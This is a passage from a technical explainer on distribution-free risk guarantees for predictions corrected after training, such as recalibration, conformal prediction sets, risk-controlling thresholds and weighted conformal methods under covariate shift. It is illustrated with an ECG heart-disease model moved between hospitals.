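# Risk guarantees for predictions corrected after training when the data distribution shifts

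## What a correction after training is, and what a risk guarantee says about it

Post-hoc correction adjusts the outputs of a trained machine-learning model (the base predictor) without changing the model's weights. It uses labelled examples that played no part in training (the calibration set) to pick a rule that turns raw outputs into corrected ones. This takes little computation and works on models whose internals are inaccessible. For many such rules, theorems bound how wrong the corrected outputs can be. The theorems that are easiest to prove assume that the calibration set and the cases met in use come from the same population. When they don't, how useful a theorem is depends on how the populations differ, which error the theorem bounds and what it averages over.

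Hospitals run into this whenever they adopt a model built elsewhere. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released classifier that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG) and gives probabilities for structural heart disease and for eleven component conditions. Its developers had trained it on patients from a Columbia University hospital in New York. Otabor's group ran it, without changing its weights, on 45,878 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It ranked patients nearly as well there: the chance that a random sick patient outscores a random healthy one fell from 0.820 to 0.790 for structural heart disease as a whole. Its probabilities for the component conditions were less reliable. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the average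 predicted probability was 40%, but 5.1% of the patients had the condition.

The model overestimates almost as badly on its own Columbia test set (34% stated, 5.3% observed), so most of the error was present before the model was moved. Other models do get worse when they are moved. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* reports that the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency grew from 0.124 to 0.210 when a frozen ECG model was tested on an outside cohort.

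### Four forms of correction

A recalibration map is a function $h$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ that replaces the predicted probability $f(x)$ with $h(f(x))$. Otabor and colleagues tried two. The first, Platt scaling, fits a two-parameter logistic curve to local labels from Boston. The second needs no local labels. It adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction, and that constant is computed from the condition's frequency in the training data. With a training frequency of 5%, a raw output of 50% becomes 5%. For aortic stenosis, this shift brought the average predicted probability to within half a percentage point of the observed frequency.

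A threshold can turn scores into a prediction set, a set of candidate labels given in place of a single answer. In the version that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use for cases with several true labels at once, the set is

$$C_\lambda(x) = \{k : f(x)_k \ge 1-\lambda\},$$

every condition $k$ whose score clears the cutoff. Raising $\lambda$ can only add conditions to the list, so it can only lower the share of a patient's true conditions that the list omits. The calibration set determines how far to raise it, and conformal methods are the main family of recipes for doing so. Where each patient has exactly one true label, the usual target is coverage, the probability that the set contains it.

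An accept-or-reject rule decides whether to release a prediction, without changing the prediction itself. The hospital might report the classifier's answer when its confidence exceeds a cutoff and otherwise send the ECG to a cardiologist. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) includes such abstaining models among its applications. The error of interest is usually the error among accepted cases, and moving the cutoff changes which cases are accepted.

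The last form is a running offset, for settings where true outcomes keep arriving. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, apply it to predictions of how long patients will stay in hospital. The corrected prediction at time $t$ is $\tilde f_t(x_t) = f_t(x_t) + \theta_t$, and once the true stay $y_t$ is known the offset moves by a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining error:

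$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\big(y_t - \tilde f_t(x_t)\big).$$

If the corrected prediction was five days, the patient stayed seven, and $\eta = 0.1$, the next patient's prediction gets an extra 0.2 days.

### Risk, source and target

Write $P$ for the source, the distribution the calibration set comes from, and $Q$ for the target, the distribution met in use. Pick a loss $\ell$, a number that is larger for worse outputs, such as 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor $g$ on the target is its expected loss on a new example:

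$$R_Q(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(g(X),Y)\big].$$

The calibration set, not the training data, defines the source. If the Boston hospital labels a random sample of its own patients and fits Platt scaling to them, source and target are the same, however much its patients differ from New York's. Shift becomes a problem when local labels are missing, too few or out of date, and someone has to calibrate on Columbia's patients instead.

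The easy theorems rely on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new example stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but independence isn't required. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no variables that come out (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each and (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. Swapping the variables doesn't change their joint distribution, so they are exchangeable, but they are dependent because a 1 in the first place lowers the probability of a 1 in the second from 1/2 to 1/4. Exchangeability does require every example to have the same distribution when looked at alone. Calibration patients from Columbia and a new patient from Boston don't meet this requirement if the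 two populations differ.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the ECG is reduced to a single score, high or low, and we have 1,000 patients at each hospital (the numbers are invented). At the source hospital, 400 of the 500 patients who score high have heart disease, as do 100 of the 500 who score low.

Under covariate shift the mix of inputs changes, while the distribution of labels given inputs stays put. The target hospital sees fewer high scores, but a high score means what it always meant:

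| Score | Source patients | Diseased | Target patients | Diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 400 (80%) | 320 | 256 (80%) |
| Low | 500 | 100 (20%) | 680 | 136 (20%) |

Under label shift the class frequencies change, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays put. Disease is rarer at the target, but sick patients produce the same ECGs as before:

| Class | Source patients | High score | Target patients | High score |
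|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 500 | 400 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Healthy | 500 | 100 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |

Under conditional shift the distribution of labels given inputs changes. Perhaps the target hospital uses a stricter definition of disease, so that fewer high scorers count as sick:

| Score | Source patients | Diseased | Target patients | Diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |
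| Low | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

The categories overlap a little. In the label-shift example, the disease rate among high scorers drops from 80% to 50% (160 of 320), so the probability of a label given the input changes too. Label shift is distinct because the new class frequencies determine the whole change.

A hospital without labels can't tell these cases apart. The covariate-shift and label-shift targets both have 320 high scorers in 1,000, so their unlabelled records look identical, but a high score means an 80% chance of disease under covariate shift and 50% under label shift. In the conditional-shift example, the unlabelled records don't change from the source. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that even with perfect knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs,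 nobody can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target without assumptions that determine how target labels depend on inputs. So any guarantee that uses no target labels has to assume something about the shift, and this is usually the assumption to worry about.

One measure of how far apart source and target are is the likelihood ratio $w(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the source and target probabilities (or densities). It is how many times as probable an example is under the target as under the source. In the covariate-shift table it is 320/500 = 0.64 for high scorers and 1.36 for low scorers, whatever their label; in the label-shift table it is 0.4 for diseased patients and 1.6 for healthy ones, whatever their score. Weighting source patients by these ratios makes them represent target patients. If the target contains a kind of patient that the source never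 has, the ratio for that kind is infinite, and no weighting of source patients can represent it.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_{x,y}|p(x,y)-q(x,y)|,$$

where the sum applies to tables like these. It comes to 0.18 for the covariate shift, 0.30 for the label shift and 0.10 for the conditional shift. A wrong diagnosis is an event, so the error rate of any fixed rule can rise by at most that much.

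The rule "call every high scorer diseased" is wrong for 20% of source patients. Its error rate stays at 20% under the covariate shift and the label shift, because the invented numbers make its errors equally common in every group, but rises to 30% under the conditional shift. The conditional shift has the smallest of the three distances, yet it is the only one that harms this rule, and the increase of 0.10 is the most its distance allows. The distance limits how much the error rate can rise, but a shift with a large distance may not raise it at all.

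### Four forms of guarantee

Let $D$ be the calibration set and $g_D$ the corrected predictor fitted from it. An expected-risk guarantee has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[R_Q(g_D)\big] \le \alpha .$$

The bound holds on average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new patient. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with 5% risk and the other half to one with 15%. The average is 10%, so the guarantee holds at $\alpha = 0.1$, but a hospital whose calibration set is in the second half runs at 15% risk for as long as it keeps that threshold. Real spreads are smaller. In the polyp-detection experiment of *Conformal Risk Control*, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed, the miss rate over 1,000 random splits averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must have exceeded 10%,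 which is consistent with the guarantee, though some of the spread is noise from scoring each split on only 781 images.

A high-probability guarantee is about the correction actually fitted:

$$\Pr_D\big(R_Q(g_D) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Only the calibration set is random here, because the risk is already an average over patients. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one calibration set in twenty gives a rule whose risk exceeds $\alpha$. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues explains that exchangeability is enough for the averaged form of conformal coverage. The high-probability form needs the stronger assumption of independent draws, because only then does the distribution of the calibration scores reliably approach the true one.

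Long-run guarantees concern a sequence of cases, with a correction $g_t$ that may change at every step:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(g_t(x_t),y_t\big) \le \alpha .$$

None of the quantities in this formula have to be random. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proves that its adjustable prediction sets reach the intended coverage frequency over long stretches, whatever process generates the data. The corresponding guarantee for the running offset is that the average signed error, $\frac1T\sum_t(\tilde f_t(x_t)-y_t)$, tends to zero. Neither result guarantees anything about a particular day. For example, the average signed error would still tend to zero if the offset made every prediction three days too long in odd weeks and three days too short in even weeks.

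A comparative guarantee puts another predictor where the fixed number $\alpha$ stood:

$$R_Q(g_D) \le R_Q(f) + \varepsilon ,$$

with $f$ the base predictor and $\varepsilon$ a small allowance, or a negative number if the claim is strict improvement. Since $g_D$ depends on a random calibration set, the inequality still needs one of the earlier qualifiers: on average over $D$, or for all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. Over sequences, the standard comparison is regret, the corrector's total loss minus that of the best fixed setting chosen in hindsight. For the running offset, a fixed offset of zero is the base predictor, so if average regret vanishes, the corrected predictions are in the long run no worse on average than the uncorrected ones.

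Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, tests whether a correction fixed in advance predicts incoming outcomes better than the uncorrected model does. The stream of outcomes is random, and the bound limits the chance of ever confirming the correction when the uncorrected model was right all along.

### Why a 10% bound is not an improvement

The label-shift hospital described earlier has 200 diseased patients and 800 healthy ones. The base rule flags every high scorer, missing 40 of the diseased patients (20%) and raising 160 false alarms. Suppose a correction reduces the missed share to a required 10% by also flagging a random half of the low scorers. It now misses 20 diseased patients but raises 480 false alarms, so total mistakes rise from 200 to 500. The correction is an improvement only if catching one more sick patient is worth 16 more needless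 follow-up scans, and the 10% bound doesn't take those scans into account.

Coverage has the same gap. A rule that lists every possible label for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest has 90% coverage on any target, without using the ECGs. Conformal methods do much better when their scores are informative, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee also holds when the scores are random noise. If the base predictor already erred on 4% of cases, a correction with a 10% bound could raise its error rate and still satisfy the bound.

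Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, note that a predictor giving every patient the overall disease frequency is perfectly calibrated. They split the mean squared error of a probability forecast $f$ into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)])^2\big].$$

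The middle term is sharpness, which is how well the forecast separates patients who will turn out differently, and the last is miscalibration. A recalibration map that gives different patients the same risk can lose more in sharpness than it gains in calibration. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model trained on a cohort from Graz was fairly well calibrated on another cohort but gave nearly everyone a similar low risk, and so added little to trivial treatment strategies.

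A running offset can meet its guarantee and still make predictions worse. In one demonstration by Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, the outcomes are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the offset starts at zero and the step size is $\eta = 0.2$. Suppose the base predictor always outputs zero, which is the best possible forecast for these outcomes. The average bias of the corrected predictions goes to zero, as guaranteed. But the offset keeps moving in response to noise, and its variance settles at $\eta/(2-\eta) = 1/9$, so the corrected predictions have a mean squared error about 11% higher than the original predictions.

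A correction may improve greatly on the base predictor and still produce poor forecasts. Otabor and colleagues score each set of probabilities by its Brier skill, which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for giving every patient the observed frequency, and negative for anything worse than that. For structural heart disease as a whole, the base predictor needed almost no correction, and the label-free shift raised the skill from 0.249 to 0.252. For pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), the same kind of correction raised it from −28.96 to −0.059. The corrected forecasts were still slightly worse than giving every patient the observed frequency of 0.6%.

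## Choosing a threshold with bounded expected loss when the data are exchangeable

If a hospital can label patients who are exchangeable with its future patients, it can choose a threshold whose expected loss is at most 10%, whatever model it has bought and whatever its patients are like. This bound may not be an improvement, but it requires very little. The rules for choosing the threshold fit on one line and the proofs are short, so it is fairly easy to find where a distribution shift breaks the proofs.

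### Split conformal prediction

Start with patients who each have exactly one true diagnosis. A score $s(x,y)$ measures how badly diagnosis $y$ fits record $x$; a common choice is one minus the model's probability for $y$. Split conformal prediction (the "split" is between training data and calibration data) sorts the scores of the $n$ calibration patients' true diagnoses and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat\lambda$, where

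$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The prediction set for a new patient contains every diagnosis whose score is at most $\hat\lambda$. With 1,000 calibration patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 901st smallest score.

The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, which is still unknown. If all $n+1$ patients are exchangeable and no two scores tie, this score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The set misses the true diagnosis only when its score has a rank greater than $k$, so coverage is exactly $k/(n+1)$, here 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model needs longer lists to achieve it.

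### Other losses

Missing the label outright is only one way to be wrong. A patient may have four conditions of which the list omits one, or a polyp detector may find most of a polyp's pixels but not all. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to any loss $L_i(\lambda) = \ell(C_\lambda(X_i), Y_i)$ that meets these conditions:

- it never exceeds some known $B$;
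- it never rises as $\lambda$ grows;
- it is at most $\alpha$ at the largest available $\lambda$.

(A technical condition, continuity from the right, ensures that a smallest acceptable threshold exists.) The rule takes as $\hat\lambda$ the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{B + L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

The $B$ in the numerator stands in for the new patient's loss, which could be that large. If no threshold passes, the rule uses the largest one. The result is an expected-risk guarantee:

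$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha .$$

The condition is $\hat R_n(\lambda) \le \alpha - (B-\alpha)/n$, where $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration set. For losses between 0 and 1 and a 10% target, the average must be at most 0.0991 with 1,000 examples and at most 0.0909 with 99. With nine examples it must be zero, and with fewer than nine no threshold satisfies the condition. If the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. At the same 10% target, it allows 99 misses in 1,000 examples, which again puts the threshold at the 901st score.

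### The proof

1. Suppose someone knew the new patient's label. Let $\lambda'$ be the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ patients is at most $\alpha$.
2. The new patient's loss is at most $B$, so any threshold that passes the actual rule also brings the average over all $n+1$ patients down to $\alpha$ or less. Therefore $\hat\lambda \ge \lambda'$.
3. The loss never rises with the threshold, so $L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda) \le L_{n+1}(\lambda')$.
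4. The threshold $\lambda'$ depends on which $n+1$ patients are in the group, but not on their order. Given the group, exchangeability makes the new patient equally likely to be any of its members. The new patient's expected loss at $\lambda'$ is therefore the group's average loss, which is at most $\alpha$ by the definition of $\lambda'$.
5. This holds for every possible group, so it also holds on average over groups.

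The rule does not push the expected loss far below the target $\alpha$ if the draws are independent, losses are never negative, and the thresholds where a patient's loss jumps are spread out rather than concentrated at fixed values. Under these conditions, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$. With losses in $[0,1]$ and a 10% target, this lower limit is 0.098 for 1,000 examples and 0.08 for 99. Half of the gap comes from allowing for the worst possible new loss, and half from the calibration average falling in steps, which may carry it past the target. They also construct losses that come arbitrarily close to the lower limit, so the factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general. For missed labels alone, the gap is at most $1/(n+1)$.

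The lower bound implies that the correction can increase the expected loss that the theorem bounds. Suppose the original threshold missed only 4% of conditions, and lower thresholds would miss more than 10%. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% target, the corrected threshold will miss at least 9.8% on average. The hospital gets shorter lists in exchange, which may be what it wanted.

### What one calibration set delivers

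In the polyp experiment of Angelopoulos and colleagues, described earlier, the average miss rate was 0.0987, which is between the theory's guaranteed limits of 0.098 and 0.1. But the standard deviation was 0.0114, so if the miss rates are roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 0.1.

A rough calculation, which assumes that each sample contributes variance in inverse proportion to its size, removes the noise from the small test sets and leaves a standard deviation of about 0.0075 from the calibration set. On that estimate, about 43% of calibration sets still give a threshold with a true miss rate above 10%, and about one in fifteen gives a threshold with a miss rate above 11%. More calibration data reduces this variation. In another of their tests, with 30,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the standard deviation was only 0.0011.

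For split conformal prediction with independent draws and no ties, the coverage of the threshold from one calibration set exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that this is because only the ranks of the scores matter, so the scores can be treated as uniform random numbers. The mean is the $k/(n+1)$ from before. At a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 calibration examples and 3 points with 99. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses this distribution as a benchmark, measuring departures from independent, identically distributed data by how far the actual distribution of coverage differs from it.

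An expected-risk guarantee leaves any single user with a nearly even chance of exceeding the target risk. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) puts the chance of exceeding a 10% miss rate at 48% with 500 calibration examples.

### Bounding the risk of the threshold actually chosen

A hospital that calibrates only once may reasonably want a higher chance that its risk is at most $\alpha$. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule under which at most a share $\delta$ of calibration sets lead to a risk above $\alpha$. The rule requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones, and the loss must again fall as the threshold grows.

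The rule uses an upper confidence bound $\hat R^+(\lambda)$ computed from the calibration losses. For each fixed $\lambda$, this bound is at least as large as the true risk $R(\lambda)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. The rule chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the bound is below $\alpha$ at $\lambda$ and at every larger threshold.

The rule can search over many thresholds using a bound that is only valid for one at a time, because the guarantee needs the bound to hold at only one threshold. Let $\lambda^*$ be the threshold at which the true risk equals $\alpha$. The chosen threshold is too risky only if it lies below $\lambda^*$, and the rule can go below $\lambda^*$ only if the bound at $\lambda^*$ is less than $\alpha$. The bound would then be below the true risk at $\lambda^*$, which happens for at most a share $\delta$ of calibration sets.

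The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the average calibration loss. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.034, so the average must be below 0.066 to meet a 10% target. If each loss is 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation is much less strict. It allows 87 errors in 1,000, compared with 99 for split conformal prediction. With 99 examples, the binomial calculation allows 5 errors and split conformal prediction allows 9. The Hoeffding margin is then larger than the target, so no threshold passes. For losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a polyp missed, Bates and colleagues recommend Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's bound, which is tighter when the losses vary little.

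The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and therefore larger prediction sets. Bates and colleagues consider a calibration set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. In their simulations, this took about 1,000 examples for a target risk of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

### A calibration set that keeps growing

Hospitals often keep labelling cases after the threshold is set, so suppose one adds each week's confirmed diagnoses to the calibration set and recomputes the threshold. The guarantee of Bates and colleagues applies to a calibration set of one fixed size, so the chance of an excessive risk is at most $\delta$ in any given week, but the chance of an excessive risk in at least one week can be much higher. Hultberg and colleagues prove, for missed labels, that any fixed schedule of margins shrinking faster than $\sqrt{\ln\ln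 n / n}$ leads, with probability one, to a risk above the target at infinitely many sizes $n$. Margins like Hoeffding's shrink this fast, so with them the chance of at least one excessive risk tends to one as the calibration set grows.

Their own rule keeps the risk at or below $\alpha$ at every size simultaneously, for all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sequences:

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\lambda_n) \le \alpha \text{ for all } n\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

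It chooses the smallest threshold whose calibration average is at most $\alpha - \gamma_n$. For losses in $[0,1]$ and $\alpha \le 1/2$ the margin is

$$\gamma_n = 1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,h_n}{n}}, \qquad h_n = 2\ln\!\Big(1+\log_2\frac{n}{m^*}\Big) + \ln\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta}.$$

Here $m^*$ is the first size at which the margin is no larger than the target. Before that, the rule uses its most cautious set, which may list every label. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, this period ends at the 53rd example. Later the margin shrinks at the $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$ rate, the fastest such a guarantee allows.

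The table compares how low the average calibration loss must be to meet a 10% target, with $\delta = 0.1$ and losses of 0 or 1.

| Guarantee | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk (conformal risk control) | 0.0991 | 0.0999 |
| High probability, one size, exact binomial | 0.0870 | 0.0961 |
| High probability, one size, Hoeffding | 0.0661 | 0.0893 |
| High probability, all sizes at once | 0.0662 | 0.0885 |

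A bound that covers every calibration set size at once is about as conservative as the crude Hoeffding bound for a single size, which seems worthwhile for anyone who plans to recalibrate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hultberg and colleagues found that a modest increase in calibration data was enough to make their prediction sets as small as those of the fixed-size method. The theorem still assumes that old and new examples are drawn independently from the target distribution, so it does not cover a calibration set that grows while the patients change. Hultberg and colleagues also have a version for a known likelihood ratio.

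### Losses that can rise with the threshold

Everything so far assumes a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. The number of misses meets this condition, but the total number of misses and false alarms doesn't, because a higher threshold gives a longer list, with fewer misses but more false alarms. This restriction is serious because a correction can meet its bound on a loss that ignores false alarms and still make more mistakes in total.

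Without monotonicity, step 3 of the proof fails, and the expected loss under conformal risk control can far exceed the target. To illustrate the counterexample from Angelopoulos and colleagues, suppose there are 100 thresholds at which every patient's loss is an independent coin flip, equal to 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, plus a last threshold at which the loss is always 0. With 19 calibration patients and a 10% target, a threshold passes if at most one patient has a loss of 1. Each coin-flip threshold has only about a 1% chance of passing, but at least one of the 100 passes in about 65% of calibration sets. The rule then selects a threshold that passed by chance and has a true risk of 30%, so the expected loss is 0.195, nearly twice the target. With more thresholds and a higher probability that the loss is 1, the expected loss can get arbitrarily close to $B$.

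More calibration data solves the problem in this example. With 99 patients, each coin-flip threshold passes about once in two million tries, and even with 1,000 such thresholds the expected loss is below 0.001. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, turn this into a general bound. If the calibration losses are independent draws, there are $m$ candidate thresholds, and the last candidate has a true risk of at most $\alpha$, the usual rule satisfies

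$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}} .$$

With 100 thresholds and losses in $[0,1]$, the excess is 0.056 for 1,000 examples and 0.018 for 10,000. To meet a 10% target with 1,000 examples, one runs the rule at $0.10 - 0.056 = 0.044$, which requires the last candidate's true risk to be at most 0.044.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already given a high-probability guarantee for such losses. For each candidate threshold $\lambda_j$, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds $\alpha$. A p-value measures how surprising the calibration losses would be if that hypothesis were true. For losses of 0 or 1, it is the probability of seeing so few errors when the true error rate is $\alpha$. The method certifies the thresholds with small enough p-values, correcting for multiple testing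 so that the probability of certifying even one threshold with risk above $\alpha$ is below $\delta$. The user may then choose any certified threshold, such as the one with the fewest false alarms, and may reuse the calibration data to make the choice. If the method certifies no threshold, it returns none.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 100 candidates, $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 examples, a threshold can have at most 71 errors and still pass, compared with 87 when there is only one candidate. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this stricter limit when the user can guess in advance which thresholds are safest. It tests them in that order, each at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. It certifies an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has probability at most $\delta$. The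 method also handles several risks at once by taking the largest of their p-values. In a test with two risks and $\delta = 0.1$, at least one risk exceeded its limit in 10% of the splits, the most the guarantee allows.

For 0-or-1 losses, Learn then Test allows more errors than the finite-grid bound, which allows only 42 in the same setting. But the two guarantees aren't quite comparable, because Learn then Test doesn't limit the risk for the unlucky 10% of calibration sets. The average risk over all calibration sets could therefore still exceed the target.

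Learn then Test could also guarantee that the corrected predictor is no worse than the base predictor, although the paper's examples don't include this. The loss would be the corrected predictor's loss minus the base predictor's, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ would be the rescaled value of zero difference. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set, every certified threshold would then give a corrected predictor whose expected loss is no higher than the base predictor's. This difference is rarely monotone in the threshold, so the earlier rules, which require a monotone loss, usually wouldn't apply.

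How much of this caution is necessary depends on the shape of the risk curve. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the conformal rule cannot avoid the $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ rate in the worst case, where many thresholds have a true risk slightly above the target and one of them is likely to look acceptable by luck. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses the opposite case, where the excess risk depends on how much the average loss changes if one leaves out each example in turn when choosing the threshold. For monotone losses the excess is zero, which recovers the original theorem. Suppose instead that each loss changes smoothly with the threshold, at a rate of at most $L$, and that the average loss does not come close to the target until it crosses it with slope at least $c$. The excess is then at most $L/(c(n+1))$. With $L/c = 5$ and 1,000 examples that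 is 0.005, a tenth of the finite-grid figure.

An object-detection test by Aldirawi and colleagues seems closer to this second case. Their loss combined missed objects with a penalty for long lists. They set a target of 0.33 and used 2,500 calibration images and 200 thresholds. The unadjusted rule had an average risk close to 0.33, so it needed no correction to meet an expected-risk target. Its risk exceeded 0.33 in about 48% of splits, much as happens when conformal rules are used with monotone losses. Running the rule at the lower level reduced this to about 1%, but the average list grew from 5.1 to 8.7 detections. A third option replaces each loss by its largest value at any higher threshold, which makes the loss monotone and restores the original guarantee, but lists then averaged 12.6 detections. The theorem for the adjusted rule doesn't really cover this test, because it requires the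 risk at the last threshold to be at most about 0.29, and the measured value was about 0.32.

### The step that fails under shift

If the new patient comes from a different distribution, step 4 of the proof for conformal risk control fails, because the new patient is no longer equally likely to be any member of the group. Steps 1 to 3 are arithmetic and hold for any $n+1$ patients.

As an invented example, suppose that at the chosen threshold the loss averages 0.04 for easy patients and 0.16 for hard ones. The risk is 0.10 in a source population with equal numbers of each, but 0.136 in a target population where 80% of patients are hard. Weighted versions of the rule fix step 4 by replacing the equal chances with chances proportional to the likelihood ratio. Another approach keeps the rule and adds a penalty based on total variation distance.

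The high-probability methods fail at a different step. Their confidence bounds and p-values remain correct for the source's risk, but not for the target's. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the source's risk more precise. With a million calibration patients, the hospital in the example would be almost certain of a 10% risk at the source and would still have a 13.6% risk at the target.

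The proof depends on the patients only through their loss curves, the functions $L_i(\lambda)$ that give each patient's loss at every threshold. The guarantee therefore still holds for different patients if their loss curves are exchangeable with those of the calibration set. A hospital can't check this without target labels, though, because computing a patient's loss requires the true diagnosis.

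## Reweighting when only the inputs shift

A hospital whose labels all come from another hospital can still bound its own risk if the two patient populations differ only in their mix of inputs. Under this covariate shift, patients with the same ECG have the same probability of each diagnosis at both hospitals. The target hospital can therefore use the labelled source patients, giving more weight to those whose ECGs are more common among its own patients than at the source.

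In the invented example with easy and hard patients, the loss at the chosen threshold averaged 0.04 for easy patients and 0.16 for hard ones. Hard patients make up half of the source and 80% of the target, so their likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and that of easy patients is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying each source patient's loss by the ratio and averaging gives

$$0.5\times 0.4\times 0.04 + 0.5\times 1.6\times 0.16 = 0.136,$$

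which is the risk at the target, found without any target labels.

### The change-of-measure identity

The same calculation works for any predictor $g$ and any loss. With sums for inputs and labels that fit in a table (and integrals otherwise),

$$\begin{aligned}
R_Q(g) &= \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,q(y\mid x)\,\ell(g(x),y)\\
&= \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(g(x),y)\\
&= \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(g(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\ell(g(X),Y)\big].
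\end{aligned}$$

The second line requires the distribution of labels given inputs to be the same in the source and the target, because it replaces $q(y\mid x)$ with $p(y\mid x)$. If that distribution has changed, the weighted average is the risk in a hybrid population with the target's inputs and the source's labels given those inputs. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) point out in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* that, for losses between 0 and 1, the target risk can exceed the hybrid risk by at most the total variation distance between the two populations.

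The third line divides by $p(x)$, so it requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient at the target must also occur at the source. If 5% of target patients are of a kind that never occurs at the source, the weighted average leaves them out, and the true risk can be up to 5 percentage points higher. Poor overlap can show up in unlabelled records, unlike a change in the labels given inputs.

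Under covariate shift the ratio depends only on the input, so a hospital can estimate it from unlabelled records. (Under label shift the identity holds with weights that depend on the class instead.)

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues used these weights in 2019 to extend split conformal prediction to covariate shift. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, sets out their method, which works as follows for a new patient with record $x$:

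1. Compute the score $S_i$ of each calibration patient's true diagnosis and the patient's weight $w(X_i)$.
2. Give each score $S_i$ the probability $p_i(x) = w(X_i)\big/\big(\sum_j w(X_j) + w(x)\big)$.
3. Put the remaining probability, $p_\infty(x) = w(x)\big/\big(\sum_j w(X_j)+w(x)\big)$, on a score of infinity.
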